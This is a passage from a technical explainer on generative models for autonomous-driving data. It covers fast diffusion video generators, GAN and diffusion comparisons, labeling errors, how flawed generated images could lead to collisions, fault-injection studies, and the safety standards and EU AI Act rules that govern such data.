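This is the generator loss that Goodfellow and colleagues recommended in 2014, written in terms of the raw output instead of a probability. Like a GAN, the finished generator also turns noise into a code in a single pass. Another loss compares the decoded frames with the real recording, which helps keep objects in place.

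The third stage can bring back a problem similar to mode collapse. It minimizes a divergence that averages over the fast model's own clips:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_x q(x)\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

Here $q$ is how often the fast model produces each kind of clip, and $p$ is how often the original model does. Suppose 1% of the original model's clips show a wheelchair user and the fast model never generates one. The divergence would be only log(1/0.99), or about 0.01. With $p$ and $q$ exchanged, it would be infinite. *ZYT-World* acknowledges this weakness and cites it as a reason for adding the discriminator, which compares the clips with real video. But the paper shows the discriminator's effect only through example images, so it's unclear whether the discriminator restores rare content.

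The developers also ran a detector on generated clips and on the corresponding real ones. In this table, an agreement of 1 would mean that it found the same objects in both:

| Model | Relative speed | FID | Agreement of detected objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 40 steps | 1 | 11.64 | 0.712 |
| Fast, 4 steps | 15.8 | 10.52 | 0.567 |
| Fast, 2 steps | 26.4 | 9.97 | 0.574 |
| Fast, 1 step | 39.6 | 11.83 | 0.581 |

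The two-step model has a better FID than the original, but its agreement is about a fifth lower. Part of the drop may come from the first stage, because the fast models can't use later frames when generating earlier ones. A company choosing between the two models by FID would pick the one whose objects match the real scene less well.

### GANs and diffusion models compared

Diffusion models have improved most in realism. Xia and colleagues list an FID of 73.4 on nuScenes for DriveGAN, a GAN from 2021, and 4.6 for their own system. But DriveDreamer, an early diffusion model, scored 52.6, so most of the improvement came after the switch to diffusion, probably from larger models and more training data.

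An older experiment compared how well the two approaches follow a label map. For *Exploring Generative AI for Sim2Real in Driving Data Synthesis*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024) used two GANs, pix2pixHD and OASIS, and ControlNet, which steers the diffusion model Stable Diffusion with an additional input. All three had learned from Cityscapes. The researchers gave them 500 Cityscapes label maps and 500 from the CARLA simulator, then used a segmentation network to check whether the generated images matched the maps:

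| Generator | Mean IoU, Cityscapes maps | Mean IoU, simulator maps |
|---|---|---|
| pix2pixHD (GAN) | 73.9 | 18.8 |
| OASIS (GAN) | 77.0 | 33.5 |
| ControlNet (diffusion) | 61.9 | 34.1 |
| Real photographs | 83.0 | |

The GANs followed the Cityscapes maps much better than ControlNet did. On the simulator maps, ControlNet scored best, but it beat OASIS by only 0.6 points, and all three scores are poor. The researchers suggest that ControlNet benefited from the simulator's exact outlines. Another possible reason is that Stable Diffusion was trained on a much wider range of images. The GANs were trained only on the city streets in Cityscapes, but the simulator maps also showed highways and villages.

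That wider training can add content from outside the road data. Zhao and colleagues found that ControlNet drew things that did not occur in Cityscapes, because the developers had kept the weights of Stable Diffusion fixed. Such content can help when road data lack something, but a company can't trace it to its own recordings.

For turning day images into night images, the training losses seem to matter more than the choice between a GAN and a diffusion model. In *Bridging Day and Night*, the diffusion methods mostly produced worse detectors than the GANs, while George and colleagues improved pedestrian detection with a diffusion model trained with a loss that penalized distorted pedestrians. The two studies used different data and scores, so their results can't be used to rank the methods, but they suggest that using a diffusion model isn't enough to keep the images consistent with their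 labels.

### Labels and rare scenes

Many driving generators draw a video to fit a layout of boxes around vehicles and pedestrians. ZYT takes these boxes from the perception system in its recording cars, without manual labeling, so it can train on millions of clips. But that system sometimes misses objects. If it misses a pedestrian, the training video shows the pedestrian but the layout has no box for them, and the generator can learn to draw people where there are no boxes.

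The layout format allows this too. A black area means that the user has set no constraint there, not that the area must stay empty. If an engineer reuses the layout as labels, some objects in the video may have no box.

Rare conditions also remain rare in the training data. ZYT discarded many ordinary clips to balance its data, yet 93.7% of the remaining clips show dry weather and only about 6.3% show rain, fog or snow. Pedestrians are also still uncommon. *ZYT-World* notes that these shares don't measure how well the generator draws each rare condition.

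### When a driving system learns or drives with a generator

Companies now use video generators for more than making extra images to train detectors. Goff and colleagues used a generator to train a driving policy, a network that turns camera images into steering and acceleration, and then used the policy in a real driver-assistance system. NVIDIA, whose Cosmos-Drive-Dreams produces training data, has also built a simulator called OmniDreams. According to *ZYT-World*, OmniDreams generates video for four cameras in two diffusion steps, while GAIA-2, from the British company Wayve, generates complete clips for five cameras.

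The comma.ai researchers had also tried a simulator that shifts the pixels of a recorded image to imitate a new camera position. Its artifacts grew as the car moved away from the recorded path, and the policy learned to infer the correct action from them. A learned generator avoids this method's geometric limits but can respond too weakly to the car's movements. When the researchers commanded a sideways drift of half a meter, the generated video showed a smaller one. A policy trained on such video might learn to steer by the wrong amount.

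DriveLaW uses the generator in the driving system itself. Its planner chooses a path from the diffusion network's internal features, which are computed from camera images compressed by a VAE. It scored higher than the systems it was compared with on NAVSIM, a planning benchmark, so compression evidently leaves enough information for most of these scenes. But the planner can't react to an object that the VAE has lost. It is also slow, taking 0.71 seconds per plan on a data-center processor. A car at 100 km/h travels about 20 meters in that time.

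Errors can also accumulate in long videos, because the generator uses its own earlier frames as input. DriveLaW's FVD, the video counterpart of FID, rose from 55.6 for 24-frame clips to 296.1 for 100-frame clips. Scores for different lengths aren't strictly comparable, but the images probably get worse. Goff and colleagues reduced the problem by adding noise to the past frames in some training examples, so the generator learned to handle flawed input.

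Another new problem is that a generator can draw the same place differently when the car returns to it. To save memory, ZYT's system keeps only the beginning of a drive and the most recent frames, so a street may have different signs or parked vehicles on a later visit. The developers added a memory that retrieves earlier views of the same place. Their examples look more consistent, but they have not separately measured how well it works.

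All this makes it harder to interpret a failure in a simulated test. Zhan and colleagues included a control that DeepRoad lacked. They regenerated real nuScenes scenes without changing anything, then made versions with deliberate changes, and ran the same planner on all of them. The collision rate is the share of planned paths that would hit something, averaged over horizons of one, two and three seconds:

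| Video | Collision rate |
|---|---|
| Real recording | 0.35% |
| Regenerated without changes | 0.59% |
| Appearance of objects changed | 0.75% |
| The car's own movement changed | 1.19% |
| Position or movement of other objects changed | 2.89% |

Regenerating the video without edits added 0.24 percentage points to the collision rate, more than the 0.16 points added by changing the appearance of objects. An engineer who compared the altered scenes only with real recordings would blame the planner for collisions that the generator caused. Changing the position or movement of other objects had a much larger effect, so those scenes are probably harder for the planner, although heavily edited video may also contain more flaws than the unedited control.

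## How could a flaw in generated data cause an accident, and what do the rules require?

A flaw in generated training images can cause an accident if the detector learns from it, the planner acts on the resulting error, and nothing else in the vehicle corrects it. In simulations, collisions were more likely both when the detector missed vehicles and when it reported vehicles that weren't there. Safety standards and EU law require developers to control the quality of their data, but they contain little specifically about generated images. The EU AI Act's data rules apply to cars only indirectly.

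### A false traffic light

Suppose a generator translates day photographs to night and erases many of the labeled traffic lights. Their boxes now surround dark background near shop signs and street lamps, which teaches a detector to report lights that aren't there. (Hallucinated lights without labels teach it to ignore real ones, and the car might run a red light.) One night the detector reports a red light next to a shop sign on an open road, and the planner brakes.

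The danger is a rear-end collision. Suppose both cars are traveling at 50 km/h, and the second follows one second, or 14 meters, behind the first. The first car brakes at 6 m/s² and stops after 16 meters, so the second has 30 meters in which to stop. Its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, during which the car travels 21 meters, and it then needs another 16 meters to stop. The second car hits the first at about 33 km/h.

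If the planner instead dropped the false light after half a second and kept the vehicle at its reduced speed, the gap would shrink only to about 9 meters. How long the error lasts therefore matters as much as whether it occurs.

### A missed pedestrian

A detector trained on images with erased pedestrians may rely on the surroundings, such as a crosswalk, to detect pedestrians. If someone crosses an unlit road far from any crosswalk, the detector's confidence may stay below the threshold for reporting a pedestrian until the car is close.

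At 50 km/h, a car that takes half a second to respond and brakes at 6 m/s² needs 23 meters to stop. If the detector first reports a pedestrian at 40 meters, the car stops in time, but if it first reports the pedestrian at 15 meters, the car hits them at about 35 km/h. Both cases would pass a test that only checks whether the detector ever finds the pedestrian.

### What may stop the error

Tracking over time can remove brief errors. Suppose the planner reacts to a light only if the detector reports it in at least three of five consecutive frames. If false lights appear at random in 10% of frames, only 0.9% of five-frame sequences pass this check by mistake. But an error learned from training data is often not random. If the detector mistakes a particular shop sign for a traffic light, it may do so in every frame, and tracking would not remove the error.

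Other sensors can detect a pedestrian the camera misses. Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*, a paper from the chipmaker Qualcomm, note that lidar works by day and night. But it performs poorly in fog, heavy rain and heavy snow, and its measurements can be too sparse to detect small objects. Lidar and radar also can't determine whether a traffic light is red. A map could show that there is no light at a given position, but the planner can't ignore every light missing from the map, because roadworks often have temporary ones.

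In *How Could Generative AI Support Compliance with the EU AI Act?*, Keser, Shoeb and Knoll (2024) list the usual checks on a vehicle in operation, including combining sensors, backup systems, fail-safe procedures and health monitoring, which looks for faulty components. Health monitoring is unlikely to catch a flaw caused by generated training data, because the camera and the computer are working normally.

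Another kind of monitor compares live camera images with the training data and raises an alarm if they differ too much. Generated data could weaken this protection. If a detector was trained only on day photographs, the monitor would probably raise the alarm at night. Once thousands of generated night images are added to the training data, it may no longer do so, even if many of those images have the wrong labels.

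### Why testing may not reveal the flaw

If the test images come from the same generator as the training images, they can contain the same errors, and the test can then give a more dangerous detector a better score. Suppose a night test set has labels for 100 traffic lights, but the translation erased 30 of the lights. A detector that finds every visible light has a recall of 70%. A detector that has also learned to report lights in the 30 empty boxes has a recall of 100%, and the test counts none of these false lights as false alarms.

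Developers already try to keep training and test data independent. According to Abbaspour and colleagues, two common mistakes are splitting consecutive video frames between the two sets and recording both sets on the same streets. They also describe a program that searches for nearly identical images in the two sets. This program wouldn't find the traffic-light problem, because images of completely different streets can still share the generator's error. Testing on real images, as recommended earlier, avoids this problem.

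### Injecting errors into a simulated car

Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026), in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, tested the later part of this chain, from perception error to collision. (This is not the group that studied license plates.) They simulated a car crossing a one-way street without traffic lights. Five other vehicles on that street had the right of way and travelled at up to 54 km/h. The car's planner looked for a gap in the traffic and adjusted the car's speed to pass through it.

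In 9,661 runs, a program could alter the list of vehicles before it reached the planner. Another 8,695 runs, without such changes, served as the baseline. The table compares the odds of a collision, meaning the number of runs with a collision divided by the number without one:

| Injected error | Collision odds, baseline = 1 | Reduction in average minimum distance |
|---|---|---|
| A real vehicle is missing | 5.20 | 1.42 m |
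| Part of the view is blocked | 4.92 | 1.85 m |
| Vehicles appear at the wrong angle | 2.52 | 1.72 m |
| A vehicle that doesn't exist appears | 2.23 | 1.60 m |
| Information arrives late | 1.81 | 1.11 m |
| Vehicles appear too near or too far | 1.46 (not significant) | 1.52 m |
| All six types | 3.09 | 1.60 m |

The published regression results imply that about 1.3% of baseline runs ended in a collision, compared with 3.9% of runs in which the program could inject errors. Missing vehicles were the most dangerous type of error, which fits the concern that detectors may learn to ignore real objects.

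The researchers also compared lasting errors with intermittent ones. For lasting errors, the program made one random draw per run, with a probability between 1% and 50% of injecting the error for the whole run. For intermittent errors, it made a new draw in every cycle of about 15 milliseconds. Both kinds of error were present about 18% of the time on average, but the odds of a collision were 3.86 times the baseline for lasting errors and 2.34 times for intermittent ones.

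The factor of 3.86 understates the danger of a lasting error, because most of those runs contained no error. If the unaffected runs had the baseline collision rate, about a fifth of the affected runs ended in a collision. An error learned from training data can easily last this long, as in the shop sign example.

The results for distance are less convincing. The average minimum distance to another vehicle was 8.62 meters in the baseline and 1.73 meters less in the runs that tested lasting errors. Only about 18% of those runs contained an error, so even if the distance had dropped to zero in every one of them, the average would have fallen by only 1.6 meters. Something else must have differed between the two sets of runs, perhaps the extra computing time the injection program needed. The collision results seem more reliable, because the odds of a collision in runs with an error probability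 of 1% or 5% did not differ significantly from the baseline.

The effects also depended on the layout of the scene. Hiding or inventing the third vehicle on the cross street lowered the odds of a collision to about a quarter of the baseline, while hiding or inventing either of the first two raised them at least fivefold. A delay of 0.29 seconds made no significant difference, but a delay of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds. A vehicle moving at 54 km/h travels almost 9 meters in 0.58 seconds.

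The experiment can't show how dangerous a false traffic light is, because no other car was following the simulated car. Braking hard for a nonexistent vehicle couldn't cause a rear-end collision, and a car that stopped and never crossed was counted as having avoided a collision. The experiment may therefore underestimate how dangerous invented vehicles are in normal traffic. The errors also came from a program rather than a detector trained on flawed images, so the experiment doesn't show how often generated data would cause them.

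### Tracing a real accident to its training data

Perception failures have contributed to accidents. Nascimento and colleagues cite crashes, deaths and recalls documented by the US National Transportation Safety Board and the press. Determining whether generated images caused such a failure is much harder.

Nascimento and colleagues also analyzed American crash reports on automated vehicles and driver-assistance systems from 2021 to 2025. They used the type of road, the vehicle's movement before the crash and any alleged injuries to show that intersections are a relevant place to test. These details help identify where crashes happen, but they don't show which images the detector was trained on.

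To attribute an accident to generated data, an investigator would first have to run the detector on the recorded sensor data and reproduce the error. The investigator would then train the same detector without the generated images, preferably several times, and check whether the error disappears. This requires the developer to have kept the training images, their labels, the settings and a record of which images came from a generator. Without these, the investigator might be able to show that the detector missed a pedestrian but not why.

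### Vehicle safety standards

A detector that learned from wrong labels can cause an accident without any part of the car breaking down. Engineers therefore distinguish this risk from malfunctions, such as a failed computer chip, which the ISO 26262 standards cover. ISO 21448 deals with functions that work as built but aren't good enough for the situation. It applies to systems that depend on sensors and software to understand their surroundings, including emergency braking and all levels of automated driving. The false traffic light falls under ISO 21448, whether the misleading images came from a camera or a GAN.

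ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, published in December 2024, extends both standards to AI. ISO explains in the introduction that AI applications are too varied, and the technology changes too quickly, for detailed requirements that would guarantee an acceptably low risk. The document instead gives principles for the safety argument that each developer has to build for its own system. One chapter covers the whole life of a dataset, from requirements and design to testing and maintenance, and another covers confidence in the software tools used to develop AI. An image generator could reasonably count as such a tool, but no chapter or annex is devoted to generated data.

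*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) explains that ISO/PAS 8800 requires a link in both directions between safety requirements and data requirements. Suppose a detector has to find pedestrians at 40 meters on unlit roads. The developer would derive training data requirements from this, such as a minimum number of pedestrians at that distance and a maximum share of erased ones. If a later check finds too many erased pedestrians, the developer can use the link to identify which safety requirement the data no longer supports.

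ISO/PAS 8800 also lists nine properties of a safe dataset. Here is how a developer might apply six of them to generated images:

| Property | Question about generated images |
|---|---|
| Correctness | Does each box still surround the labeled object? |
| Completeness | Do the images cover every condition in which the car will drive? |
| Independence | Did the generator train on any of the drives used for testing? |
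| Representativeness | Do the conditions occur as often as on real roads? |
| Temporality | Are the generator's source recordings recent enough? |
| Traceability | Which photograph, generator version and settings produced the image? |

The remaining three are accuracy, integrity and verifiability. The question about recent recordings matters because streets change. Reis and colleagues report that ISO/PAS 8800 treats aging data as a threat to a dataset's suitability, for example when new types of vehicle appear. A new image from a generator trained on old recordings can show the traffic of several years ago. Reis and colleagues also mention data reused from a different sensor setup. A generator trained on such data can reproduce the look of a camera that the new car doesn't have.

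Representativeness and completeness can conflict. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues, 2025) measures representativeness by comparing how often each combination of conditions occurs in the data and on the road. One of its measures, used above for sharpened images, is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between these frequencies. If rainy nights make up 2% of real driving but 20% of the training images, and all other conditions count as one group, the distance is ½ × (0.18 + 0.18) = 0.18. A developer may want this difference in training data, because 2% would provide too few examples to learn from. In a test set, however, it would distort an estimate of the overall accident risk unless the developer weighted the scenes to match real driving.

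The real shares are uncertain, so Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues calculate a range for the distance instead of a single number. Even a distance of zero would not show that the images are correct, because a dataset could have exactly the right share of rainy nights and still have boxes around pedestrians who have disappeared from the images.

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticizes ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that engineers have already translated the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into targets for the AI component, such as a maximum error rate. According to the paper, such targets don't exist for level 3 systems, which drive by themselves under certain conditions but may ask a human to take over. Without a target, a developer could find that 1% of pedestrians are missing from the generated images but couldn't determine whether that is acceptable.

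The same problem arises when generated images serve as test scenes. EU Regulation 2022/1426, on automated driving systems, includes a credibility assessment for virtual tests. Useful evidence would include the control used by Zhan and colleagues, who regenerated real scenes unchanged and measured how many more collisions this caused.

### The EU AI Act

Article 10 of the EU AI Act sets rules for the data used to train and test high-risk AI systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 10* page, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, the data must fit the system's purpose, be representative enough for it, and contain as few errors and gaps as possible. The data must also reflect the place where the system will operate, as far as its purpose requires. A carmaker or camera operator covered by this article couldn't assume that a generator trained on German streets was suitable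 for Portugal.

Several requirements in Article 10 clearly matter for generated or synthetic data, although the article doesn't mention either. Developers must have suitable procedures for documenting where data come from, labeling them, and finding gaps and biases. A translated night image has two origins, the day photograph and the recordings that trained the generator, so a careful developer would document both. The article also calls for particular attention to bias when a system's outputs influence its later inputs, which could apply when a company trains a new generator on an old one's output.

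A combination of datasets may meet the quality requirements even if the individual datasets don't. Generated images of rainy nights could therefore fill a gap in real recordings. But the article sets no maximum share of generated images and doesn't require a final test on real ones, so developers have to justify the share they use and their choice of test images themselves.

These rules have only a limited direct effect on cars. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs explains in *AI Act and the Auto Sector* that vehicles need official approval, known as type approval, before they go on sale. In the 2024 version of the AI Act reproduced by ETO Agora, Article 2 applies only a few of the Act's articles to high-risk AI in products covered by certain older laws. The type-approval law for vehicles is one of those laws, and Article 10 is not among the articles that apply. The 2026 amendment also changed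 Article 2, so manufacturers need to check the current wording.

The data requirements can still affect cars through future vehicle rules. Article 107, quoted in DATUREX's *Amendment to Regulation (EU) 2018/858*, adds a paragraph to the type-approval law. It requires the Commission to take the AI Act's high-risk requirements, including those on data, into account when adopting certain additional rules on AI safety components in vehicles. Keser and colleagues describe AI for automated driving as high-risk under the Act, but this classification alone doesn't require a carmaker to comply with Article 10 directly.

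The amendment also narrows the definition of a safety component. According to the introduction to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the provider must intend the system to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. A system intended only for convenience or user assistance doesn't qualify. Automatic emergency braking clearly has a safety purpose, while a camera that only helps drivers find a parking space probably doesn't.

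ISO/PAS 8800 doesn't cover cameras that watch roads, because ISO limits it to systems installed in mass-produced road vehicles. The AI Act may cover some of these cameras directly. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) notes that the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III include uses in law enforcement. A police system that sharpens and reads license plates could be included, depending on its exact purpose, but a camera that only counts cars for traffic statistics would not. The Commission has published draft guidelines on the high-risk classification, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

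Operators of high-risk systems now have more time to comply. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives December 2, 2027 as the new start date for the duties on Annex III systems. For high-risk AI in regulated products, the date is August 2, 2028, but this postponement doesn't make Article 10 apply directly to type-approved cars.
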